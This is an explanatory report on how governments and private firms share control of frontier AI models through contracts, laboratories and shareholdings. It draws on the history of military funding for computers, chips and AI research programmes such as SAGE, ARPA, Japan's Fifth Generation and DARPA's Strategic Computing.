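# Military and government partnerships with private firms in frontier AI development

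## What does it mean for a state and a private firm to develop AI together?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the firms that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These firms are private, and investors and customers provided most of the money for their models. Governments want the technology for intelligence work, cyber defence, weapons and ordinary administration. Firms want contracts, secure buildings, electricity, permits and secret data from governments. People call the resulting deals partnerships. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of policy options, distinguishes partnership from two other options for a state: taking over existing developers or starting its own project. Still, the word covers anything from a software subscription to a jointly owned company, so it gives little idea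 of who can do what with the finished system.

### From chips to a working model

Building a frontier model begins with chips. A few companies design the processors, specialised factories (fabs) make them, and the AI firm or its cloud provider installs tens or hundreds of thousands of them in data centres. The firm also gathers data: text, code, images and practice tasks with answers that a computer can check. In training, the chips run this data through the model again and again, and each time a program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A long first phase trains the model to predict what comes next in a text. Later phases train it to follow instructions, solve problems and decline certain requests. The finished weights are stored as a set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. In the last stage, deployment,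 the firm runs the weights on servers and takes customers' requests over the internet, installs a copy at a customer's site, or publishes the weights for anyone to download.

A state can enter this chain at almost any point. It can subsidise a fab, supply land and power, lend a public supercomputer, open its archives as training data, pay for a training run, test a model before release, or just buy access once the model exists. Involvement at one point does not give it control over the others. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a project run by the United States and its allies that would work with chip designers and fabs, cloud companies that have operated large clusters, and model developers.

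Plain purchases can involve several firms too. In June 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, proposed contract terms for large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. The proposal set separate duties for the model's developer, its operator, the integrator who configures it and the service provider (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). The company that signs the contract may not develop, operate or configure the model.

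### The forms of partnership

The simplest form is the procurement contract, in which the state pays the firm for a product or service. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority*, most purchases by the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) follow procurement statutes and the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a large rulebook of standard terms. An advance purchase is a procurement contract for something that does not exist yet. Governments bought Covid-19 vaccines this way in 2020. The firm can show the order to its investors, and the state takes the risk that it will no longer want the product when it arrives. In AI, a state could order a quantity of computing time, or a model that passes a stated test.

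Under a research contract, the government pays a firm to work on a question and report what it finds, and the firm usually gets paid even if the results are disappointing. Under US law, the firm can generally keep title to what its staff invent, while the government receives a free licence to use the invention. For software, the Pentagon's standard rules give the government a broad licence if it paid for the whole development and a narrow one if the firm did. This matters a good deal for frontier models because private money has usually paid for the expensive part of development before a government gets involved.

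An other transaction agreement is a US contract form outside most of these rules. Officials and the firm start the agreement from a "blank sheet of paper", according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. The Pentagon uses the form mainly for prototypes, and payment can be tied to [milestones](#) or set at a fixed price.

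The form appeals to firms because it lets them avoid the government's special demands on cost accounting and intellectual property. Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*, a guide for Pentagon buyers, lists these demands among the barriers that keep newcomers away. To use the form for a prototype, the Pentagon must meet one of four conditions: a "nontraditional" contractor or non-profit research institution takes part, all the significant participants are small or nontraditional, industry shares the cost, or a senior official approves an exception. The nontraditional category is broad enough to include Microsoft, which appears there in GAO's data with $1.7 billion over fiscal years 2021 to 2024. If the firm won the prototype work competitively and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can order production without a new competition.

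Pentagon commitments under such agreements rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024. These agreements are more flexible than standard contracts, but they let officials see less of what the contractor spends. Partly for that reason, officials planned to return to standard contracts for producing ten of the 18 weapon systems that GAO examined.

A cooperative research and development agreement joins a public laboratory with an outside partner under a law that dates from the 1980s, the U.S. Code's *Cooperative research and development agreements*. The laboratory contributes staff, equipment or know-how but no cash, while the firm may also contribute cash. PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §3710a*, a plain-language summary of the statute, describes a joint work statement that sets out each side's tasks and rights, and confidentiality that can last up to five years. Such an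 agreement suits testing, since a laboratory with classified knowledge of nuclear weapons, for example, can examine a model without either side buying anything.

In a consortium, several firms do research together, often with public money, and share the results. The Pentagon uses the word more loosely. Its consortia are pools of companies, universities and non-profits interested in a particular technology. A management organisation sends them the Pentagon's requests and passes on the money. About half of the Pentagon's spending on prototype agreements between 2021 and 2024 went through such pools. Members may well compete for the same award, and membership alone does not necessarily require them to share anything.

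A contractor-operated laboratory is a site that the government owns and a firm, university or non-profit runs under contract. Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, both founded for the atomic bomb project, are American examples. They belong to a wider class of 41 federally funded research centres (Gallo, 2026, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*). The contractor can hire and pay more freely than the civil service. It also sees sensitive government and supplier data that an ordinary contractor would not, and in return the centre may not use that access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. Contracts run for up to five years at a time but can be renewed for decades. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. The federal government funded $31.3 billion of the centres' $31.8 billion in research spending in 2025,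 according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics.

In the remaining two forms, the state owns shares. In a jointly owned company, state and private owners hold stakes in a separate firm, which owns the plant and patents. For example, the British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, which enriches uranium, and two German utilities own the rest. In a minority shareholding, the state buys less than half of an existing firm, as the US government did with the chipmaker Intel in 2025. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) describes the Intel purchase as an interesting precedent for AI. Shares give the state a claim on profits and usually votes, but its influence depends on the terms of the deal. The US government, for instance, took no seat on Intel's board.

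Few of these arrangements are joint ventures in the legal sense. Courts in common-law countries generally look for parties who pool resources in one undertaking, share its profits and losses, and share control over it. A supplier that sells a ministry access to a model does none of this. The jointly owned company fits the description, and some research consortia come close. In the other arrangements, the state has the rights its contract gives it but no general say in the business.

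### Six control rights

What a state can do with a system depends on six control rights: who pays for it, who owns the weights and patents, who hosts it, who may use it and for what, who decides on release, and who may inspect it. The Cairo Review similarly divides the debate over nationalisation into custody, release authority, access and final decision rights, with seizing a company only at the far end of the range.

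A state and a firm can easily divide these rights between them. Ownership of the weights is a legal title, while hosting is physical possession. A ministry with a usable copy on its own servers may be able to keep running a model during a dispute that would end its access to an online service the same day, regardless of who owns the weights. Rights of use cover who may use the model and for what purposes, and the purposes tend to cause more trouble. Release rights include deciding whether to withhold or retire a model.

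Inspection can range from running test questions to reading training records, and its usefulness depends heavily on which models it covers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on models that firms use internally, argues that a government partner would want to see those models too, especially if firms stop releasing their most advanced systems. A right to test the delivered product would not cover internal models.

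The table gives the usual starting point for each form. The entries lean on US practice, and bargaining can move nearly all of them.

| Form | Who pays | Who owns weights and patents | Who hosts | Who may use it, and for what | Who decides on release | Who may inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract | State | Firm; state may own custom work | Firm, cloud provider or state | State, within its licence; firm sells to others | Firm | State, for the delivered product |
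| Research contract | State | Firm, with a licence for the state | Usually firm | State under its licence; firm commercially | Usually firm, within secrecy rules | State, through reports and audits |
| Other transaction agreement | State, sometimes with a share from the firm | Open to negotiation | Open to negotiation | Open to negotiation | Open to negotiation | Open to negotiation; often less sight of costs |
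| Cooperative research agreement | Each side bears its own costs; firm may add cash | Usually whichever side makes the invention, with licences to the other | Laboratory or firm | Both, under the agreement | Each side for its own work | Both, for the joint work |
| Consortium | Members, often with the state | Members, under its rules | Members or a shared site | Members; state if the terms allow | Members | Members, and the state as funder |
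| Contractor-operated laboratory | State | State or operator, with rights for the state | State's site | State sets the purposes | State | State |
| Advance purchase | Investors first, state on delivery or partly before | Firm | Usually firm | State, for what it ordered | Firm | State, against the specification |
| Jointly owned company | Both owners | The company | The company | As the owners agree | The board | Owners, through the board |
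| Minority shareholding | State pays for shares only | Firm | Firm | Shares alone give no right of use | Firm | State, as a shareholder |

### An invented example

Suppose a defence ministry wants a model that reads aircraft maintenance reports and predicts which parts will fail. A firm has already spent $1 billion on a general model. The ministry pays it $30 million to fine-tune that model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised body of data, in this case 200,000 of the ministry's own reports. The ministry's lawyers borrow from the GSA terms for the contract. GSA published its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March, a narrower proposal in June, and the final clause on 28 September. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) compares the final clause with the June proposal.

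The ministry owns its reports, the model's answers and the "custom developments", and the firm keeps the underlying model. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the final clause preserves this division and bans using government data to train other models unless the contract expressly allows it.

Fine-tuning sometimes produces a small file of adjustments that does nothing without the base model, and sometimes a complete new set of weights, though most of their value comes from the billion the firm spent. The March draft classed fine-tuned models as custom developments, which the ministry would own. But under both drafts the ministry's licence to use the firm's system ended with the contract, and the June draft added that the firm need not disclose its weights. A ministry that did not negotiate for a working copy could end up owning a model it cannot run.

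The firm and the ministry therefore have reason to negotiate over where the adapted model is hosted. The firm keeps possession of the model if it runs in the firm's cloud. If the ministry insists on its own servers, the firm has to deliver the weights in some form, and the ministry takes possession of them without gaining title to the base model.

The drafts differed most on permitted use. In March the licence covered "any lawful Government purpose", but by June it covered only the purposes in the contract. If the ministry later wanted the same model to help plan air strikes, the March wording would allow this as long as it was lawful, while the June wording would require new terms. Both drafts also ruled out refusals based on the firm's own discretionary policies, but neither could force the firm to retrain the model or alter its weights. A firm can switch off a filter that causes refusals,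 but if a refusal comes from training, it is unclear what the drafts required.

The March draft reserved the adapted version for the government, so the firm could not sell it to an airline. But the firm may license the base model to anyone, publish it or replace it. To protect the ministry, the firm promises to make reasonable efforts to provide 30 days' access to a major successor before withdrawing the old model.

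The ministry can inspect the model it bought. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the final clause allows the government to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses, and to suspend use of the model at any time. Neither power lets it inspect a stronger model that the firm may be training.

For its $30 million, the ministry gets its data, the adaptation, a defined right of use and a right to test, plus possession if it negotiated for it. The firm keeps the base model, its other customers and the decision about what to build next. A ministry that paid for the whole training run at a contractor-operated laboratory would start from a much stronger position on hosting, release and inspection.

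Nationalisation would go further and transfer the firm or its assets to the state. Soft nationalisation leaves the firm in private ownership while the state's control over it grows through many separate measures.

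## Did military money create the computer industry?

In the late 1940s, the US government had almost complete control over the country's electronic computers. It paid for them, owned or housed many of them, chose their tasks and decided how much outsiders could learn about them. By 1970, firms such as IBM designed computers mainly for business customers, and the government was one buyer among many. Military money clearly helped to build the industry. Whether it created the industry is harder to say, and depends on what the money bought and who kept the results.

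### ENIAC and its patents

ENIAC, the first American electronic digital computer, began as a wartime project to compute artillery firing tables. The US Army paid for it, and a University of Pennsylvania team led by J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly built it with some 18,000 vacuum tubes. Mowery's *Federal policy and the development of semiconductors, computer hardware, and computer software* gives an estimated cost of $750,000, taken from the economist Kenneth Flamm's *Creating the Computer* (1988). The war was over by the time ENIAC worked, and its first job, in December 1945, was a hydrogen bomb calculation for the Los Alamos laboratory.

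The Army paid for ENIAC, but Eckert and Mauchly applied for the patent in June 1947, using an application that an Army lawyer had prepared. They had started a company by then, and the patent rights later passed to Sperry Rand, the successor to the firm that bought the company. The patent was granted in February 1964. According to History of Information, Sperry Rand then charged other firms a royalty of 1.5 percent on the electronic computers they sold. IBM, which made most of them, was exempt because it and Sperry Rand had already exchanged patent licences.

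Honeywell, a rival manufacturer, challenged the ENIAC patent, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota declared it invalid in *Honeywell Inc. v. Sperry Rand Corp. and Illinois Scientific Developments, Inc* (1973) after a trial of more than 135 days. US law barred a patent on anything in public use more than a year before the application, and ENIAC had done the Los Alamos work and appeared before the press before that cutoff. The court also found that the invention derived from an earlier machine by John Atanasoff at Iowa State College. *The Electronic Computers, Part 3* (2017), a historical essay, disputes this and finds nothing in ENIAC's detailed design that matches Atanasoff's computer. The dispute affects who deserves credit for the invention, but public use was enough to void the patent.

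The Army had meanwhile made the more valuable idea, the stored program, free to everyone. Operators had to rewire ENIAC for each new problem, but its planned successor, EDVAC, would keep its instructions in memory, where they were easy to change. The mathematician John von Neumann described this design in a 1945 report that circulated so widely that the Army's patent lawyers ruled its basic ideas unpatentable. Von Neumann then built a machine along these lines at Princeton with money from the Army, the Navy, the Atomic Energy Commission and the electronics firm RCA. The plans for that machine also circulated, and laboratories around the country built copies. Mowery thinks the armed services encouraged this sharing because they expected to need a large industry and many trained researchers to make use of computers.

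### Whirlwind, SAGE and IBM

Building computers was risky for a private firm in the late 1940s because nobody could say what a new design would cost or whether it would work, and there were few customers. Cost-plus contracts removed much of this risk. Under such a contract, the government reimburses the firm's costs and pays a fee on top. If a component fails and the engineers have to start again, the government also pays for the second attempt. When the contract ends, the firm still has its engineers and what they learned.

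Engineering Research Associates, a company in Minnesota, depended mainly on contracts of this kind. Two engineers who had worked on codebreaking for the Navy founded it with business partners in January 1946, and the Navy moved its own computing laboratory there to keep the group together in peacetime. The firm later built 20 copies of one computer for the Navy and the codebreakers of the National Security Agency, at about $895,000 each. Remington Rand, an office machine maker that had already bought Eckert and Mauchly's company, bought Engineering Research Associates in 1952.

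The Whirlwind computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) shows how much a sponsor could end up paying. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) tells its history in detail. The project started in 1944 as part of a Navy flight simulator. Its leader, Jay Forrester, soon decided to build a general-purpose computer fast enough to respond to events as they happened. He had planned to spend $875,000 over two years, but by 1947 his estimate was almost $3 million. By 1949, Whirlwind was using nearly 65 percent of the mathematics budget at the Office of Naval Research, which planned to cut the project's funding from $1.15 million to $250,000 a year.

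The Air Force rescued Whirlwind after George Valley, an MIT physicist studying how to defend the country against Soviet bombers, realised that the computer could process radar reports. The Navy spent about $3.6 million on the machine and the Air Force $13.8 million. Forrester's group replaced Whirlwind's unreliable memory tubes with small magnetic cores, which became the standard form of computer memory and remained so until the early 1970s.

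SAGE, the air-defence system that grew out of Whirlwind, had 23 centres, each with one computer running and another on standby. Operators followed aircraft on screens. The Air Force opened the first centre in 1958 and the last in 1963, at a total cost of $8 billion to $12 billion. By then the Air Force feared missiles more than bombers, so SAGE was out of date as a defence almost as soon as it was complete.

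SAGE was an excellent contract for IBM, which built 56 computers for the system and earned over $500 million, or roughly $9 million per machine. At the peak, 7,000 to 8,000 IBM employees worked on it. Noble, in *IBM Research Center*, writes that the Air Force provided more than half of IBM's revenue from electronic data processing in the 1950s, mostly through SAGE and partly through a bomber programme. IBM also applied what it had learned from SAGE to SABRE, the reservation system it built with American Airlines.

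The government owned the SAGE computers, but IBM had the manufacturing experience, and MIT licensed core memory to IBM and many other firms. MIT collected $25 million in royalties from non-government sales, which was more than the Navy and the Air Force together had paid for Whirlwind, not adjusted for inflation. Kenneth Olsen, a Whirlwind engineer, left to found Digital Equipment Corporation and later said the company was based entirely on Whirlwind technology.

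SAGE's programmers also took their skills to other employers. RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, won the contract for much of SAGE's software and had to train most of the people who wrote it. In 1956 it moved the work into a separate non-profit, the System Development Corporation. Air Force pay scales limited the salaries the corporation could offer, so it did not try to stop other employers from hiring its staff. By 1963 it had trained more than 10,000 people, and 6,000 of them had left for other organisations. Training programmers this way was expensive, but universities barely taught programming in the early 1950s.

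### The first buyer of chips

An integrated circuit, or chip, puts several transistors on one piece of silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments invented it in 1958 with little military funding, but his employer knew that the armed forces would pay well for small, reliable electronics. Mowery compares the prospect of large orders to a prize that led the firm to pay for the research itself, because it could expect a buyer if the research succeeded.

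The first chips were very expensive. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) recalled that many cost more than $100 and that the government was at first the only customer. Two programmes turned this demand into mass production. MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory chose chips for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and the Air Force chose them for the Minuteman II nuclear missile. In 1962, Texas Instruments won a contract to design 22 special circuits for Minuteman.

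The first Apollo orders were small. EEJournal reports that the laboratory bought 100 chips from Fairchild, a young California firm, at $43.50 each in February 1962, and another 200 at $29.10 each in April. A third order, for 1,000, followed five weeks later. Texas Instruments, meanwhile, had failed to ship 64 hand-built parts priced at $1,000 each.

Larger orders brought down the cost of production because the firms learned from each batch how to spoil fewer chips and make them faster. Mowery cites an estimate that every doubling of cumulative output cut the cost of these early semiconductors by 20 to 30 percent. At 25 percent, a chip that costs $100 at the start costs about $5.60 after ten doublings, when the firm has made roughly a thousand times as many. A company with no early customer would be stuck with costs near $100 a chip, and few businesses would buy chips that expensive. The government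 paid for the first doublings, and commercial demand could then pay for the rest.

By 1965, some chips for industrial equipment sold for a dollar. These were different products from the Apollo chips, so the price gap overstates the effect of learning. Competition also caused some of the reduction. When Fairchild cut its prices in 1964, spokesmen for Texas Instruments and Hughes told Electronics (1964) that Fairchild was dumping chips that had failed government specifications. If they were right, military production also supplied the civilian market with cheap rejects.

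Mowery gives the government's share of US chip sales. The last column multiplies this share by the total.

| Year | Total US chip sales | Government share | Computer makers' share | Government purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% | 0% | $4 million |
| 1965 | $79 million | 55% | 35% | $43 million |
| 1969 | $413 million | 36% | 44% | $149 million |
| 1974 | $1,204 million | 20% | 36% | $241 million |
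| 1978 | $2,080 million | 10% | 37.5% | $208 million |

The government spent about 50 times as much on chips in 1978 as in 1962, before adjusting for inflation. Its share of the market fell because other buyers' purchases grew much faster.

The Minuteman nuclear missile probably did at least as much as Apollo to make chips cheap, since it was the largest single consumer of them by 1965. Apollo often gets more credit than it deserves. FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) repeats a documentary's claim that NASA bought 60 percent of US chips by the mid-1960s. That can hardly be a share of spending, since the whole government's share was smaller in 1965. The Computer History Museum's *1962* reports that the Apollo computer consumed 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, or $4 million to $6 million in total, while the industry sold $40 million worth in 1964 alone. NASA may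 have bought a larger share of units than of spending, or bought chips for other spacecraft.

### Rules that spread the technology

A first buyer can also leave a country with one strong supplier and no competition. US policy worked against this in several ways, some unrelated to defence budgets.

The Pentagon feared that a missile programme would stall if its only chip supplier had production trouble or went out of business. It therefore required a second source, another American company that could make an identical part. The original supplier had to share its design and enough of its production methods with that company for the copy to work, but it could then bid for orders that it would otherwise have missed.

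The Pentagon was also willing to buy from newcomers. Established electronics companies received most federal research contracts in the 1950s. In 1959, new firms got only 22 percent of them but made 63 percent of semiconductor sales. European defence ministries mostly gave both research money and orders to their usual suppliers.

Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947 while looking for better parts for the telephone network. Before announcing the discovery, its managers showed it to senior military researchers, partly to find out whether the military would classify it, as they feared. The military did not, and it later paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings of a Bell Labs symposium on transistors.

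AT&T shared its semiconductor technology partly because the Justice Department had filed an antitrust suit against it in 1949, and it did not want to look like a monopolist in a second industry. Under the 1956 settlement, it confined its business to telecommunications and licensed its semiconductor patents at nominal rates to anyone who asked, usually in return for access to theirs. IBM settled a separate antitrust suit the same year and agreed to license its patents at low royalties. Young computer and chip firms could therefore use the leading companies' inventions without much fear of a lawsuit. Without these settlements, which the Justice Department negotiated, defence spending would have had a narrower effect.

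### ARPA's computing office

The Pentagon founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite. In 1962 ARPA set up an office for computing research under J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted people to work with computers interactively. At the time, most users handed over a stack of punched cards and waited for the results. The office's budget, $15 million in 1965, was small compared with SAGE's but far more than any other government agency spent on computing research.

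The office gave this money out with little paperwork. A programme manager with a promising idea had to persuade only the office's director and then ARPA's director before work could start. Most managers were researchers on leave, and they funded teams for several years at a time. They also favoured a few universities, chiefly MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, where the first large American AI laboratories developed.

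Project MAC at MIT was the best-known result and received $25 million between 1963 and 1970. It worked mainly on time-sharing, in which one large computer switches among users so quickly that each seems to have it alone. MIT already had a time-sharing system, partly funded by the National Science Foundation. Project MAC connected it to terminals across the campus and then built a larger one with General Electric and Bell Labs. About $1 million went to MIT's AI laboratory. Licklider justified the project to the military as research on command and control, but he wanted to change how people used computers in general.

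ARPA wanted firms to take up this research so that the Pentagon could buy better computers on the open market. By 1967, twenty firms were competing in a time-sharing business worth $20 million a year. Bell Labs left Project MAC in 1969, when the project's new system was still years from being a product. Two Bell Labs researchers, frustrated with that system's complexity, wrote the simpler Unix operating system. Licklider's successors turned to networks, and in 1969 the office began to connect its research sites through ARPANET, from which the Internet later developed. ARPA had chosen the people and the broad direction of the research, but it kept little exclusive control over the results.

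### How much did the military create?

The case that military money played a decisive role is very strong for the first decade. *The Federal Partnership with U.S. Industry in U.S. Computer Research* finds that most of the significant American computer projects in those years depended on government money, usually from the military. Flamm counted at least 19 government-funded projects that produced electronic computers between 1945 and 1955. According to the National Research Council, the government provided roughly three-quarters of the field's funding before 1960. At seven leading firms, federal funds paid for 59 percent of computer research between 1949 and 1959.

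Flamm also argues, in *Targeting the Computer*, that these programmes had a high social rate of return, meaning that society gained much more than the government spent. This is a good reason to approve of the spending, but it doesn't show that the industry would not have appeared without it. The historian Paul Edwards argues in *The Closed World* (1996) that the military shaped the technology as well as paying for it, since the wish for central control over a nuclear war favoured machines like Whirlwind that could respond in real time. SAGE supports his argument, because a bank in 1950 had no obvious reason to order a real-time computer.

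The companies that came to dominate the computer industry were older than its military contracts. *Computing the American Way* traces IBM, Burroughs, NCR and Remington Rand to the office-machine business of the late 19th century. They already knew how to sell, lease and repair machines that processed records. IBM's punched-card equipment had prepared it well for computers, and its customers wanted faster machines. Bell Labs invented the transistor and Texas Instruments the chip, both mostly with private money, although the Pentagon later funded about a quarter of Bell's transistor research.

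IBM's 650, the best-selling computer of the 1950s, gives some support to both sides. Before committing to full development, IBM forecast that it would sell 250, including 50 to the federal government, and the expected government orders influenced its decision to go ahead. But business demand eventually brought sales to 1,800. Fifty government machines would have been less than 3 percent of that total.

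Britain's experience suggests that military money alone was not enough. British codebreakers were using Colossus, an electronic machine for attacking German ciphers, in early 1944, almost two years before ENIAC was running. They had ten by the end of the war. The government then had most of them dismantled and kept the project secret until the 1970s, so no company could copy the design or advertise its part in it. Mowery contrasts the British military's secrecy about computers in general with the American practice of circulating plans.

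Secrecy is probably only part of the explanation. Colossus did one specialised job, and some people who knew about it went on to build early computers at British universities anyway. Britain also spent less. The economist Franco Malerba, whom Mowery quotes, says that Britain was scaling back its missile and space programmes in the late 1950s as the United States expanded its own, and that Britain put more of its research money into government and university laboratories.

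On balance, the claim that military money created the computer industry is too strong, though it is close to the truth for the first generation of American machines. Companies would very likely have built business computers without the Cold War, since the customers and the office-machine firms already existed. But they would probably have built them later, with more expensive chips and far fewer programmers. How much later is a guess, because no country developed computers with a large business market and no military demand.

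### What the state still controlled

By 1966, the federal government had no more than 10 percent of the computers installed in the United States. It kept more influence over the fastest machines, which weapons laboratories and codebreakers needed and few businesses could use. In 1972 it bought more than 40 percent, by value, of computers in the highest performance class, but by 1980 its share had fallen to slightly more than 13 percent.

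A customer with a small share of the market could no longer expect IBM, the largest manufacturer, to follow its wishes. When MIT looked for hardware for its second time-sharing system in the mid-1960s, IBM was unwilling to modify its machines, even though ARPA was paying, so MIT gave the work to General Electric. IBM took up time-sharing later, after Project MAC's early results convinced the company that customers would want it.

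The Pentagon's influence over commercial software also declined. Around 1960 it required the general-purpose computers it bought to support COBOL, a programming language for business tasks. It bought so much custom software that COBOL spread throughout the industry. In 1984 it tried again with a language called Ada, but commercial developers largely ignored the language. Chips for military equipment had fallen behind commercial ones by the 1970s. A Pentagon programme begun in 1980 to close the gap missed its objectives and cost nearly $900 million instead of the planned $200 million or so.

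The government could still decide how to use the computers it owned and what to keep secret about them, but it had no similar control over what IBM developed next or sold to others. However, its legal powers did not depend on its share of computer purchases. In 1968, under threat of another antitrust case, IBM began to price its software separately from its computers, and independent software companies gained a market that IBM had largely kept to itself.

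## What did joint programmes of governments and computer firms achieve?

By the mid-1970s, no government bought enough computers to steer the industry through its orders alone. Japan and the United States then tried a more deliberate method, in which officials, rival firms or both agreed on a goal in advance, pooled money and worked towards it for years. Five of these programmes, which ran between 1976 and the mid-1990s, serve as rough experiments, with different aims, budgets and owners but no control group.

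### Japan's chip and computer projects

In 1974, Japanese officials and computer makers learned that IBM was planning a "Future System" of computers whose memory chips would have much greater capacity. Okuyama, who runs the Japanese chip company Floadia, compares the shock to the Mongol invasions and the arrival of American warships in the 1850s. Japanese firms had just finished developing 4-kilobit memory chips and were starting on 16-kilobit ones. At three years per generation, they would have reached one megabit in 1988. IBM appeared to be moving twice as fast.

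The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) responded with the VLSI project, which ran from 1976 to 1980 and included Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VLSI Project* puts the cost at about 70 billion yen over four years, including 29 billion yen in subsidies, which left the firms to pay almost 60 percent. All five firms sent researchers to a joint laboratory, where they worked with competitors and staff from a state laboratory.

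The museum's page on that laboratory, *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*, calls the project highly successful, though an industry museum is likely to favour it. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that Japanese chipmakers dramatically increased their share of the world market in the early 1980s. Americans complained that the Japanese government was "targeting" their industry. But the telephone company NTT had already started its own chip project, so the five firms would probably have made some of this progress without a joint laboratory.

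In 1982, MITI began the Fifth Generation project, which had the much less certain goal of producing computers that could reason with knowledge as well as calculate with numbers. It relied on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. For example, given records of where each aircraft's parts were made and a rule that parts from a certain factory need a second inspection before flight, the computer could list the aircraft that should stay on the ground. The project's institute, ICOT, planned to make this fast by running many processors in parallel, as ICOT's *Aim of the Project* explains.

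*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project received 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers. The government paid for the research, and computer makers lent staff to the institute, ICOT, which had a working prototype by 1992. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992), an outside assessment by a German computer scientist, praised the gains from parallel processing and the use of logic to design machines and software together.

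Critics pointed out that the project had produced no commercial product. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that it was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive and that its main purpose was basic research for the international community. That is a fair defence of the researchers, who built what they had promised, but almost any competent research would count as a success by that standard. MITI's earlier joint software projects had mostly failed to meet even their own goals, because of poor planning and disagreement about what to build.

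### Strategic Computing: a billion dollars for machine intelligence

Japan's Fifth Generation programme worried the US Congress and gave American researchers a good argument for more funding. In 1983, DARPA (called ARPA until 1972) started a programme called Strategic Computing and spent just over $1 billion on it in ten years. Roland and Shiman (2002) tell its history in *Strategic Computing*, using interviews and internal papers. DARPA commissioned their study but later withdrew its funding, and the historians never got full access to the agency's records.

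Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, drew the programme as a pyramid. Infrastructure for researchers formed the base, with chips above it and then new kinds of computer, mostly parallel ones. AI software came next: vision, speech, language and expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. Machine intelligence was at the top. Kahn wanted to fund the most promising work at every level and see what became possible.

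The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* reports that Kahn thought it almost futile to name the products of uncertain research in advance, but his boss, Robert Cooper, accepted that they had to do so to get a larger budget. DARPA therefore promised each service one application: a vehicle that drove itself for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and battle management software for the Navy. Cooper also expected these applications to drive the research, because the teams developing the underlying technology could use a military requirement with a deadline to work out what to deliver and when.

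The vehicle was the hardest test of this idea. DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, while available machines managed 30 to 40 million. The computers also had to fit into no more than 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt of power. Clinton Kelly, who managed the applications, asked vision researchers for a realistic schedule and then added about 20 percent to their targets. They objected, and he settled for milestones that they still thought too difficult.

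DARPA then awarded the contracts in the wrong order. It hired the aerospace firm Martin Marietta to build the vehicle in August 1984, but most of the groups meant to supply better vision software got their contracts between January and August 1985, and three joined later. DARPA had also added an extra demonstration in May 1985, so Martin Marietta had to use equipment it could buy immediately.

The vehicle passed the test, covering 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, or just under 3.5 kilometres per hour. It steered by camera for 870 of those metres, and the rules allowed it to drive without the camera for up to a quarter of the way. But the software that located the road could work one day and fail the next. Low autumn sun glittered on pebbles in the tarmac, and dirt from heavy vehicles hid the edge of the road. One program worked only on flat ground, another handled hills but not curves, and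 a third handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

Martin was rewarded at each demonstration for driving a particular road on a particular day, so the firm chose cautious, narrow solutions. ADS, a company DARPA had hired to write planning software for the vehicle, produced an obstacle-avoidance program that worked only on roads, so it could not even test the program in a car park. Researchers elsewhere had expected to try risky software on the vehicle, but Martin needed it for rehearsals and ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration. Roland and Shiman call this "the tyranny of the demonstration". Carnegie Mellon University proposed to build its own test vehicles from Chevrolet vans, at less than $1.2 million for the first two.

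The demonstrations only partly explain why the vehicle failed. Computers became far more powerful during the programme, but Roland and Shiman found that vision benefited less from this than any other branch of AI. The machines could process the images, but nobody had a method that reliably turned them into a description of the scene. A deadline can speed up research that lacks money or effort, but here the researchers were missing an idea. Expert systems had a similar problem. DARPA wanted a general-purpose tool that could be filled with any specialist's knowledge, but its contractors never produced one.

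Technical difficulty explains the programme's failures in vision better than poor management does, though steadier managers would surely have wasted less. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, who had drafted the plan, all left within months of each other in 1985, and budget cuts followed. But speech recognition and language software had the same unstable management and still met or exceeded their goals from 1983. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the history, also concludes that many of the programme's goals were premature.

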